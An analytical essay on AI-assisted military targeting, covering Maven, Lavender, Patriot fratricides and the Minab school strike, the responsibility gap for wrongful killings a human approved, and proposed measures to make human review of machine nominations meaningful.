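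In his *Written Statement for the Record* to Congress in May, Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven and a related data platform with enabling American forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" within weeks. He also said they had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Elsewhere in the statement, he said the time needed to synchronise targeting across the region had fallen from weeks to hours, so "seconds" presumably refers to particular steps rather than the whole process from sensor to strike.

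Stanley described Maven as a set of tools that "amplify human judgment". His figures cover users, data and targets struck, but not how many nominations officers rejected, how long they spent on each, or how often they were wrong. The figures therefore do not show whether Maven amplifies human judgment. An army could report the same 13,000 strikes whether its reviewers all worked like Marek or all worked like Lena.

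### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. The Decoder gives an estimate of 120 children killed, WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* reports 165 deaths in total, and Klare reports more than 170, most of them pupils.

The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a military investigation had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible and that outdated targeting data may have led to the mistake. Officers at Central Command had used coordinates based on old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to WRTV. People who spoke to The Washington Post (2026) also thought the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list.

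Information that could have saved the school existed before the strike. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. Investigators found that others had missed the note and that the relevant computer systems did not exchange data, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that public sources also showed a school there and that satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance. But a reviewer who had only the old file and did not compare recent pictures with earlier ones would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

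The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a more damaging account, which CNN's sources gave in July. The Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts that old intelligence needed rechecking. Three sources said that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings of this kind for the sake of "expediency", and that this had contributed directly to the strike. If they are right, people went ahead despite the software's alerts that the evidence was old, not because the software had made them complacent.

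### Whether AI contributed

No published finding establishes that AI chose the school or caused the strike. The military was investigating whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, according to the New York Times report quoted by Futurism. Unnamed former military officials told Semafor early on that humans were at fault because they had fed the platform outdated data, but their account alone cannot settle the question.

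Officials also told The New York Times that the bombing was ultimately "human error", whatever the investigation might find about the software. This claim applies the tool model in advance rather than drawing a conclusion from the evidence. It assumes that because a human approved the strike, any mistake in it must be a human's. The investigation could show that this describes what happened poorly, for instance if nobody who approved the target could have seen how old the data were.

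AI could have contributed in several ways, and the evidence for them differs:

- A model could have nominated the school, or raised its priority, because it resembled a military site. Published reports leave this open.
- The platform could have passed on an old human judgment in a form that made it look current. Semafor's sources describe stale data going into Maven, but not what reviewers then saw on their screens.
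- The pace that the software made possible could have tempted officials to skip checks. "Expediency" fits this explanation, but commanders also hurried in wars without AI, and CNN's sources, as The New Arab relays them, do not blame the software for the haste.

The Pentagon had evidence almost immediately that a missile had struck the site of the school, an official told the Associated Press (2026). Four months later, it had released no findings. An independent investigation had begun in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), a strongly partisan account of a Bloomberg story, put the earliest release after the 3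 November elections.

### The hearing of 16 September 2026

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in the House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI while the Minab findings were still secret. Oliverio reported that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. According to the report's headline, this is because targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate.

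The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's official notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and an ethics centre at the University of Massachusetts. None represented the Pentagon or a company that makes targeting software. Their testimony is informed opinion about a risk, but it is not evidence of what happened in Minab.

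The best support for the witnesses' warning came from Stanley, who had told a different House panel four months earlier that Maven cut timelines to seconds, and presented this as an achievement. If those seconds include the human's check, the witnesses are right, because nobody can call a patrol or compare two satellite pictures in that time. If they cover only the computer's part, officers may have gained time for checking. Congress could ask which it is. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) proposed in *Questions for Congress* that members question defence officials about the use of AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm.

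### Knowledge and control in the three cases

| | Patriot, Iraq | Lavender, Gaza | Minab, Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the supervisor received | A radar track classified as an incoming missile | A person with a high score | A site on a target list; AI's part in listing it is unsettled |
| Evidence that could have exposed a mistake | Identification signals and data from other radars, both unreliable | Raw intelligence, which officers did not have to examine | Recent pictures, an analyst's note, alerts about old data |
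| Time for the check | Not published | About 20 seconds, according to one officer | Not published |
| Share of nominations refused | Not published | Not published | Not published |

In all three cases, a human apparently could have stopped the attack, so the power to overrule was probably real. The supervisors differed much more in what they knew or could have found out.

The Patriot crews come closest to lacking the knowledge that moral agency requires. A crew that distrusted its display had no dependable second source, and would not have had time to look for one if a missile was incoming. The crew could judge how far to trust the system, but could hardly tell whether a particular object was an aircraft.

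Lavender's reviewers may have been in a better position, because the raw intelligence existed and the army merely did not require them to read it. An officer who could have read the file but did not still meets the knowledge condition, which requires only that he could have found out what he was doing. This would not hold if his commanders had set a pace that made reading impossible. The published accounts do not show which was the case, and the answer may vary between officers.

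At Minab, knowledge and control seem to have belonged to different people. An analyst knew that the site had changed but was not the person who approved the strike, and whoever approved it may never have seen the note. The same problem with tracing arose for the officer and her engineers. The senior officials in CNN's account are an exception, because they had been warned that the intelligence was old and could have ordered a new check. They therefore met both conditions fairly well, at least for the decision to go ahead without that check. They did not need to know about the school to see that a years-old file might be wrong.

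### Bad data, permissive rules and haste

Some of this harm would probably have occurred without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence staff mistook it for a Yugoslav military agency, and the databases meant to catch such errors did not show that the embassy had moved there. The Minab strike, as the preliminary findings describe it, could also have happened with paper files. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that the main problem was how close the school was to a military object, not AI, though he had no inside knowledge. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, which is a fault whatever software the staff used.

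If the reviewer in Minab had only the old file, more time would not have let her correct the bad data either. She needed a recent picture, and someone had to be responsible for getting it.

Permissive rules are a separate problem, and Abraham describes Israel's policy on casualties in Gaza as permissive. If an army allows its officers to kill a militant's family along with him, careful review will not save the family. An officer who spends ten minutes confirming that the man is a militant, and then bombs his home at night within the rules, has supervised the machine properly. The people who wrote the rule made the decision that killed the family. AI still matters because a permissive rule does more damage when it applies to 37,000 names than to the few hundred that human analysts can produce.

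The supervision itself is most clearly at fault where evidence was available and nobody was required to look at it. This was true of the 20-second check, if the officers described it correctly. It was also true of the ignored alerts, although the people who ignored them were supervising human intelligence as much as they were supervising any machine.

Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that Western militaries cannot keep their current standard of oversight while targeting at machine speed, and should redesign it. The argument is sound for a Patriot crew facing an incoming missile, but weaker for targets that stay where they are, because the technology does not force reviewers to hurry. At ten minutes per name, 20 reviewers could have checked all 37,000 names on Lavender's list in about 39 eight-hour shifts. At the same rate, they could have checked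 the 13,000 targets in Iran in about 14 shifts.

These calculations are rough, because ten minutes is too short where someone must send a drone, people move between the check and the strike, and forces consider more targets than they attack. But the calculations suggest that a brief review was largely a staffing choice. In Minab, time was hardly the constraint, since the analyst noticed the changes years before the war.

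Summers adds that legality is only part of the decision. In British practice, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful attack may still split a coalition or lose the help of local people. A reviewer who only confirms that a target is male does not establish whether the strike would be lawful or whether forces should carry it out.

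### Refusals that prevented harm

Documented cases of a supervisor stopping a machine's mistaken attack are hard to find. Petrov is still the usual example, but he was judging a warning of a nuclear attack, not a target nominated by a machine. Riggs's account of the Patriot displays offers an indirect clue. If the system marked American aircraft as missiles on several occasions and batteries shot down only two aircraft, something prevented the other shots. A sceptical operator may have held fire, or the false track may have vanished before anyone could fire.

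Lavender's reviewers presumably rejected some nominations too, because they checked targets' sex to catch a known kind of error. Each woman they removed from the list would be a real case of a human correcting the machine. The check required little judgment, since any clerk with a population register could have done it, but it may have saved lives.

Refusals are also less visible than disasters. A wrongly approved strike leaves bodies, photographs and sometimes an inquiry, but when an officer rightly rejects a strike, nobody outside the headquarters learns that the building was on a list. The alerts in the Pentagon's platform, for example, may have led someone to recheck another school and drop it from the list without any journalist finding out. The scarcity of known cases is therefore weak evidence that supervisors rarely help. It is no evidence that they often do, and an override can itself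 be a mistake, as it apparently was when the crew of the Vincennes rejected a correct identification.

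## Who answers for a wrongful killing that a human approved

Officials called the Minab bombing "human error" while investigators were still working out what had happened. Even if the officials were right, many people contributed to that strike, and they could have gone wrong in different ways. The same goes for the officer with two minutes. Suppose she approves the building, and the rockets kill nine civilians in what turns out to be an ordinary apartment house. This could have come about in several ways:

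- Her file included a clear picture of a playground beside the building, and she did not open it.
- A patrol had reported families there, but its report sat in a database that nobody had connected to the targeting software.
- The developer's tests had shown that the model often mistakes apartment houses with many aerials for command posts. The officials who bought the model knew this, but nobody told her.
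- An enemy staff had used the building until that afternoon. They left, families moved in, and no available source could have revealed the change in time.

### Answering for a death and deserving blame for it

If a surgeon performs an operation properly and the patient dies, she still owes the family an explanation. She is responsible in the sense that they can rightly ask her to justify what she did, but she does not deserve blame if her justification is good. Simpson applies this distinction to autonomous weapons. He thinks that some individual or organisation is always responsible for a killing by such a weapon, but that sometimes nobody deserves blame.

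Devitt describes a traditional account on which a person deserves blame for a harm only if her faulty action caused it or contributed significantly to it. The fault may be intentional, reckless (she foresees the harm and does nothing to prevent it) or negligent (she never considers a harm that was probable). She must also have met the account's conditions for knowledge and control.

The officer contributed to the nine deaths however they came about, so she owes an account of what she saw and why she approved the strike. But she is clearly at fault only if she didn't open the picture, and even then it matters whether she had time to. Making amends is a separate matter, since a government can apologise to the families and compensate them even if nobody in it did wrong.

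### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that the usual way of assigning responsibility for machines fails once the machines learn. Normally the operator answers for what a machine does if it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer answers if it does not. If a man burns down his house with a candle, that is his fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame. An operating manual gives the operator control over the machine by telling him what it will do.

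A machine that keeps learning after delivery changes its own behaviour, so no manual can fully describe it. Matthias gives the example of a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and some mistakes are unavoidable because the system learns by trial and error. Matthias concludes that in a growing number of cases nobody has enough control over a machine to be fairly held responsible for it.

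In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an aircraft, run by a very advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The programmers may have warned the buyers that this could happen, and they cannot predict the choices of a machine that learns from experience. The commander sent the aircraft out, but if it really chooses its own targets, it seems unfair to punish her for a choice she did not control. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who make choices their commanders do not fully control but are too young to bear responsibility for them.

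Sparrow thinks this makes the weapons unethical to use, because a just war requires that we can hold someone responsible for each death. That is the minimum respect we owe the people killed, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and for what reasons.

Neither argument applies easily to the software that nominated the apartment house. The software does not choose to strike anything. Engineers can also freeze a model after testing it, so that it stops changing, and then measure how often it is wrong. Matthias dismisses such statistics because a high success rate does not rule out a particular error, but a person who knows the error rate and goes ahead has accepted a known risk. As Sparrow points out, an officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts that some shells will land off target, and we hold her responsible when they do.

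### The human who approves

Matthias and Sparrow both considered whether a human check would solve the problem. Matthias discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without a senior pathologist. In a footnote, he considers having an expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, which he calls a "trivial solution". He rejects this because the program is meant for places that have no expert, and a hospital that could supply one would not need the program. His argument doesn't hold in general, since many hospitals and headquarters buy software to save the time of experts they already have. It does apply to an officer who has nothing to check a nomination against. She cannot verify it, so her headquarters is in the same position as a place with no expert.

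When Sparrow contacted the manager of an American programme to build military robots, the manager quickly insisted that a human would approve any use of lethal force. Sparrow accepts that this would avoid his dilemma in the short to medium term, though he expects armies to drop the requirement as battles speed up. He also notices that a version of the problem remains even with a human involved. Engineers were developing cockpit displays on which an AI interprets radar data and shows the pilot moving icons marked as friend or foe. Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if an icon is wrong and the pilot fires, but he does not answer. The officer is in much the same position. Her approval closes the responsibility gap only if she had enough knowledge and control to answer for the strike. If she didn't, the gap remains even though the army can blame her.

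Elish (2019) calls people in this position "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the blame for a system's failure, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, while the technology keeps its good reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, because they thought it had too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the gauge they relied on showed a full tank. Managers had also put up with a troublesome filter for weeks. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error.

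Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. At the most extreme angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, which came back each time a pilot correctly began to lower the nose. Airbus had already started replacing that type of sensor, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

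Elish partly explains this by how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it does so and the handover still goes badly, the software has met its standard, so only the pilot can have failed. The tool model can work the same way in a headquarters, because software defined as only advising never counts as the part that failed.

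A person who serves as a moral crumple zone can still be partly at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The safety driver was looking at her phone, but the software had also failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the manufacturer's automatic braking. Devitt notes that Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one the year before, although psychologists have known since the 1940s that people who monitor a machine alone lose attention. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault, but she took much more of the blame than her share of control justified.

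Operators do not always take the blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the public learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. By contrast, people usually learn of a bombed apartment building within hours, long before anyone has examined the software. If officials then say "human error" without naming anyone, they may spare the officer, but they still deflect blame from the software and the people who bought it.

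### The officer

If she had time to open the picture of the playground but didn't, she was negligent. A long run of correct nominations explains her lapse but does not excuse it. If her commander allowed 72 seconds for each building and the picture took a minute to load, most of the fault is his. She could not have known about the patrol's report or the developer's tests, so she has to account for those mistakes but does not deserve blame for them.

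Someone might object that the officer should not have taken the job. A surgeon who operates after two nights without sleep cannot excuse her mistakes by saying she was tired, because she knew it when she began. Similarly, an officer who agrees to review nominations she knows she cannot check may be negligent or even reckless before she approves a single strike. Lukas Filler, whose DKI APCSS chapter warned of a "moral car wash", holds commanders to a similar standard. A commander who cannot explain when and why a system is reliable has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it, and her ignorance disqualifies her if she never looked into the matter.

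The comparison with the surgeon works less well for a lieutenant than for a general. A surgeon can postpone the operation, but the army assigns a lieutenant to her post, and if she refuses, another lieutenant will take her place. She may also discover only after some weeks how little she can check. Under a fair standard, she would have to find out what the score measures and how often the software is wrong, and report it if nobody can tell her. If she asks and her superiors falsely reassure her, they are to blame instead. If she never asks, or learns that she cannot check anything and says nothing, she is at fault. The deaths are then the foreseeable result of that one failure, which is a different fault from misjudging the apartment house.

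Filler also separates traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, from accountability, which belongs to a human being. A log may record that the officer clicked "approve" at 21.14, which identifies the last person to act. To establish whether she was at fault, investigators would need to know what was on her screen, whether the picture had loaded, and how many other nominations were waiting. A log that included these details could help clear her or count against her.

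### The commander

One reply to Sparrow is that armies already know how to assign responsibility for acts that several people bring about. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the chain of command solves the problem for autonomous weapons because it distributes responsibility among people at different levels. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that arguments like Sparrow's wrongly assume commanders have no control over whether such weapons do harm. On his view, a superior can be morally responsible for a harm because she is in command.

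This is more persuasive about targeting software than about Sparrow's imaginary aircraft, since the software makes no free choices that could come between the commander and the result. But she controls a risk, by deciding to use the system, setting the pace, and approving the rules for checking. She may know that one strike in ten hits the wrong building but have no way to know that tonight's strike on an apartment house will. So she answers for accepting that rate, and if she knew it and carried on, she cannot call the result an unforeseeable accident.

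Criminal liability is narrower than this. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is liable for war crimes by her forces if she knew or should have known about them and did not take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Miller, a legal scholar whom Devitt discusses, infers that commanders must understand the purpose, capabilities and limits of their weapons and restrict where and when they use them. But the doctrine applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. Software cannot commit one, and an officer who honestly mistakes an apartment house for a command post usually has not, because the relevant war crimes generally require that the attacker meant to hit civilians or knew that the harm would be excessive.

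A US Navy rule fits the case better. Filler describes a captain who is asleep in her cabin when her ship collides with another through negligence. The navy relieves her of command, although she was not on the bridge, because a captain is responsible for building a crew that acts responsibly without her constant supervision. She loses her post, a penalty an organisation can impose for a failure of leadership without treating her as if she had steered the ship herself.

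By that standard, an inquiry into the nine deaths would examine how long the commander gave her reviewers, whether they could suspend the time limit, and what she did when someone told her that a source was missing. She bears more blame than the officer if she had heard that the patrol reports were not reaching the targeting cell and did nothing. If the families moved in that afternoon and her staff had taken every reasonable precaution, she still has to answer the survivors' questions, but punishing her would be unjust.

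### Developers and integrators

A developer who hides a known weakness is plainly to blame. One who discloses it has a good defence, and Sparrow thinks responsibility then passes to whoever sends the weapon into battle anyway. Matthias's account of operating manuals suggests a limit to this defence. A manual gives the operator control because she can learn from it what the machine will do. If the warning about aerials is in an annex sent only to the purchasing office, it gives the officer no such control. The officials who received the warning and did not pass it on are at fault, and so perhaps is a developer who had reason to know they would not.

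*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) draws attention to another group, the integrators, who fit an AI system into an organisation's existing procedures and equipment and explain the needs of developers and users to each other. Nobody notices them when they do their job well, and people usually overlook them even when something goes wrong, blaming "design faults" or "user error" instead.

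Müller and colleagues use cryptography as an example. They write that the mathematics behind most types of cryptography is very robust, and that the weaknesses usually arise where people use it. In 1942 the Japanese navy repeatedly used the same codeword for Midway, which helped American codebreakers discover that it planned to attack the island. Better integration would have taught the users to change their codewords.

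Their article concerns decisions to go to war, but armies also need integrators for tactical advice. The unconnected database is a typical integration failure: the developer built a model that worked, the officer judged what she saw, and the patrol filed its report, but the database was not connected. In Minab, too, investigators found that the relevant computer systems did not exchange data.

Müller and colleagues also explain why integrators may not deserve the blame. Senior officers can overrule integrators and dismiss those who are outside consultants, which gives integrators reason to keep quiet. If an integrator asked for the patrol reports and a general refused to pay for the connection, the general is at fault. If she noticed that the reports were missing and never mentioned it, fear of losing her contract is a poor excuse, because people's lives were in danger.

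Adding integrators to the list need not make anyone else less to blame. If the integrator and the commander each knew about the missing reports and could each have fixed the problem alone, neither is less to blame because the other was also negligent. A longer list does let each person point to more of the others. Elish cites Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 counted this "problem of many hands" among the barriers to accountability for computer systems.

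### The officials who approve the system

Simpson thinks AI will move responsibility from commanders to the institutions that authorise the systems and regulate their use. A commander would only have to confirm that these institutions had approved the system for the situation she faces. If she then accepted its recommendation and the result was bad, she would not be to blame.

She also loses any claim to praise. For centuries armies have honoured commanders such as Nelson and Napoleon for an instinctive understanding of battle. If software makes most of the decisions, Simpson expects a "post-heroic era", in which leadership survives among soldiers who face danger directly but not at headquarters.

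His view is right about the undisclosed test results, because the purchasing officials knew that the model confused apartment houses with command posts and the officer had no reason to suspect it. But it is too generous to her about the playground, which she could have seen and they could not. An officer who spots washing on a line and stops a strike has done something admirable that nobody in procurement could have done for her. If she can earn credit for noticing such things, she can also deserve blame for not bothering to look.

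### Deaths that are nobody's fault

Simpson accepts that an army may use a weapon that will sometimes kill innocent people by mistake, as long as the expected good outweighs the harm. Some of these deaths will then be tragedies for which nobody is to blame. Suppose an army relying on human analysts kills 60 civilians by mistake in every 1,000 strikes, and the software reduces this to 20. The officials who approved the software are responsible for accepting the 20 deaths and must be able to justify them. If they have done everything else properly, the 40 lives saved are a strong justification.

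Such cases are rarer than they sound, because Simpson requires the risk to non-combatants to be as low as is technologically feasible, not just lower than before. If connecting the software to the patrol database would have reduced the 20 deaths to 12, the army cannot call all 20 blameless. The number of strikes also matters. If the software lets the army carry out 5,000 strikes instead of 1,000, its mistakes kill 100 civilians, compared with the 60 killed by the analysts' mistakes, even though each strike is safer.

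### The state

After the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, it paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and later agreed to pay China $28 million for the building. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. The United States could pay without first establishing who in the agency was at fault. A state is itself responsible for violations by its armed forces, and it can compensate people even where it admits no violation.

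There is also a moral case for holding the state or its army responsible, apart from its ability to pay. Devitt draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who argues that armies tend to blame civilian deaths on accidents or a few bad soldiers. Many of these deaths are predictable results of rules of engagement, procedures and training, which only the organisation can change. Critics reply that an organisation cannot feel guilt. But if Erskine is right that institutions can deliberate and revise their policies, an army can recognise that its rules led to nine deaths and improve them, which is much of what we want from a person who accepts blame.

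Collective responsibility can also shield individuals inside the organisation from blame. A ministry that pays the families but keeps its findings secret makes some amends without telling them who was responsible and why, which Sparrow says they are owed.

### Whether there is a gap at all

Several philosophers doubt that AI creates a responsibility gap. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that the ways we hold people responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, say that when an autonomous machine causes harm, either no one is to blame or people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. For them, the important question is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable.

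The deaths in the apartment house mostly support them. Someone is to blame if the officer ignored the picture, if a general refused to connect the database, or if officials withheld the test results. If the families arrived that afternoon and nobody could have known, nobody did wrong. None of these is a case where someone clearly deserves blame but we can't find the person who deserves it.

A responsibility gap is more plausible when many people make small mistakes. Perhaps an analyst tagged the patrol's report carelessly, an integrator put off connecting the database by a week, the commander shortened the time limit slightly during a busy night, and the officer looked at the picture for three seconds when five would have been enough. None of them deserves severe blame, but nine people died who would have lived if any one of the four had done better. It seems wrong to call the deaths a blameless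 accident or to treat any of the four as a killer. The army itself is the best candidate for blame, because it could have foreseen that small mistakes would coincide and built in some margin for them. Anyone who denies that armies can deserve blame will probably have to admit a gap here.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks why we should mind responsibility gaps. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes no sense, just like a calamity that bothers nobody. This seems right about the phrase, but it does not settle how much such gaps matter. A death that nobody could reasonably have prevented is terrible for the family, but it is not an injustice that someone has escaped answering for. It is more worrying if an army can create gaps on purpose, by arranging its work so that nobody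 ever knows enough to be at fault. Filler argues that any gap in accountability for military AI results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice. If so, the people who made that choice can answer for the gap and for the deaths that follow from it.

### Taking responsibility in advance

An army could also try to close the responsibility gap by agreement. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high rank accept responsibility beforehand for whatever autonomous machines do, even if she has no other connection to their actions. They regard this as a duty she takes on in return for the prestige of her office.

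If a general signs such a declaration for the targeting software, the victims' families know whom to ask, and she has a strong motive to find out how the software was tested. But her signature cannot make her guilty, just as an innocent man who volunteers to serve a murderer's sentence does not become a murderer. Kiener (2022) similarly rejects the idea that commanders can make themselves liable to blame and punishment in this way, but argues that people can make themselves answerable for harm by AI, even after it has happened. On this view, the general could properly bind herself to explain the strike, apologise and make amends, which is much more than families usually get.

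In 2022, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard described a related idea, the "moral gambit", in which people who design or deploy an unpredictable weapon hope that it will do no unintended harm and accept that others will hold them responsible if it does. Taddeo and Blanchard think this is permissible for non-lethal autonomous weapons but not for lethal ones. Software that nominates buildings for rocket strikes is not an autonomous weapon, but the strikes are just as lethal. Their reasoning suggests that accepting responsibility is no substitute for checks that make the software's mistakes rare and predictable.

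It also matters who accepts responsibility in writing. A general can demand more tests, slow the pace or withdraw the system. But if the army asks the lieutenant at the screen to sign a statement accepting full responsibility for every strike she approves, she gains no control by signing and may not feel free to refuse. The statement would make her a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system she has little control over.

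### Refusing to use the software

Filler argues that a commander cannot avoid guilt by leaving the software switched off. If a precise and tightly constrained AI system is available and she chooses a slower or less discriminating human process because it is more familiar, she accepts avoidable deaths for the sake of her own moral safety. He calls this a form of "dirty hands", the philosophers' term for the guilt leaders bear when every option open to them does harm.

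Under the invented figures above, a commander who refuses the software kills 40 more civilians in every 1,000 strikes. Probably no one would hold her to account for those deaths. When software contributes to a death, journalists and lawmakers ask about the software, but a mistake by a tired analyst with a map looks like an ordinary misfortune of war. The 40 people have as strong a claim to an explanation as the nine in the apartment house.

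Filler's argument depends on her having good reason to believe that the software is better. He also writes that commanders cannot ethically use a system they cannot reliably understand in the circumstances, and that a simpler, more predictable system may be preferable to an advanced one that nobody can follow. These claims support different conclusions when a system performs very well in tests but nobody can explain why. Good evidence about its errors in similar towns might count as enough understanding, but a vendor's average from somewhere else would not.

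A commander who cannot reliably tell homes from command posts in a particular street, with or without the software, can decide not to fire rockets into it. Treating the decision as a choice between the software and the analysts leaves out this option.

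## Ways to strengthen human judgment or move it earlier

Armies could deal with weak supervision by making more decisions in advance, as limits on where, when and what their forces may attack. For example, a commander who rules out rockets for a whole street has made a decision about every building on it before the system nominates any of them as a target. Armies could also improve the final review, so that an officer with two minutes to decide gets what she needs to judge a particular building. Supporters of the two approaches disagree about when humans judge well.

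### Making the final review real

In a scenario on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, a commander has ninety seconds to authorise a strike. The strike goes well, but the commander thinks about it for the next six months. Nobody had written a standard or operating procedure for those ninety seconds, so the commander had to improvise one and was lucky that it worked.

A headquarters could write such a procedure beforehand. The table lists six measures the procedure might include. The speeds assume a 20-person review cell that would otherwise make the thousand decisions an hour that US Army leaders hope for.

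| Measure | Condition it serves | Cost in speed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer judges before she sees the advice | Control | One extra judgment per case | Reduced over-reliance in a meal-planning task, but Holbrook's participants answered first and still reversed most disputed answers |
| Evidence from another source | Knowledge | Minutes for a second camera, perhaps hours for a patrol | Few hospital studies separate independent checks from primed ones |
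| A minimum of ten minutes per case | Knowledge | 120 decisions an hour | Belgian cadets attacked about as often with 15 seconds as with 4 |
| A limit of six cases an hour per person | Knowledge and control | 120 decisions an hour | Indirect: attention fades when people monitor machines for long periods |
| Protection for those who refuse | Control | Seconds per case | A related scheme protects pilots who report mistakes |
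| Audits with planted errors | Shows whether the other measures work | 5 per cent, if one case in 20 is planted | Airports use this method with baggage screeners |

The officer is looking at this building only because the software picked it, so it is hard for her to judge it before she sees the machine's advice. Her headquarters could hide the score and the label, mix nominated buildings with ordinary ones, and ask her what each building is. But if half the buildings were ordinary, the cell would get through only half as many nominations.

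A ten-minute minimum has a different weakness, because an officer who decides in one minute may spend the other nine waiting. A limit on the number of cases gives her the same total time but lets her divide it, so she can spend a minute on a tank in an open field and half an hour on an apartment block.

Protecting people who refuse a strike takes little time, but commanders may like this measure least, because it restricts what they can do to a subordinate whose refusals they think foolish. A headquarters could start by requiring the same short written reason for an approval as for a rejection, so that approving is no longer easier. It could also attach each rejection to the building's file, so that another cell sees it if the building comes up again. Since the 1970s, American pilots who report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA have had some protection from penalties. This is only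 a partial precedent, because refusing a strike in wartime is a bigger step than reporting a wrong altitude.

An army learns little from auditing rejection rates, because a headquarters rarely finds out which nominations were wrong. At airports, software inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags, so supervisors know what each baggage screener should have found. An army could similarly plant known errors among its nominations. Of 50 planted errors, Lena, who catches 40 per cent of wrong nominations, would reject about 20, and Marek, who catches 10 per cent, about five. A reviewer who handled six cases an hour, one in 20 of them planted, would need about 21 eight-hour shifts to see 50 planted errors. The army would have to make sure that approving a planted case did not cause any weapon to fire. It would also have to watch for officers who reject every doubtful target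 for fear of failing a test.

Software can help with audits too. Filler notes in a chapter for DKI APCSS that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, while an AI system can record in detail the information it considered and the options it rejected.

### The comprehension test and Johnson's safeguards

Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026), an article by the New Delhi defence analyst Khyati Singh, proposes three tests for human control of targeting. Under the comprehension test, the operator must be able to explain why the AI recommends this target. She need not understand the code, but she must know what data the system uses, roughly how it reaches a recommendation, and where it fails. For example, it might not be able to tell a fighter with a weapon from a civilian with a shovel. Under the time test, she must have long enough for a real legal assessment.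 Under the legal agency test, she must be able to dismiss any recommendation, however confident, because of what she knows about the context or even a "gut feeling".

The comprehension test helps meet the knowledge condition, and much of it takes no time during a strike, because an army can test officers on the system's general weaknesses before they review any nominations. If nobody at a headquarters can pass, the commanders have learned something important about their software. But an officer could pass and still be unable to check a nomination. For example, she may know that the model confuses aerials with washing poles but be unable to tell which one she is looking at. Singh's article reports no trial of the tests.

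Her defence of gut feelings is harder to accept. A feeling that something is wrong may come from years of experience that the officer can't put into words, or from tiredness. Planted errors would also help tell the two apart. If an officer's unexplained rejections are right much more often than chance, her commander has reason to respect them.

Johnson wrote his proposals for strategic crises, but they would also apply to tactical advice. He wants mandatory override mechanisms, systems for calibrating trust, and training specific to the context in which people will use the software. A mandatory override serves the control condition, provided the officer has the time and evidence to use it. Calibration and training serve the knowledge condition. A display could show the officer how often the model had been right about buildings of this type at dusk, which would be more useful than a general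 score. Such a display could mostly be prepared before the battle, though someone would need to collect the results.

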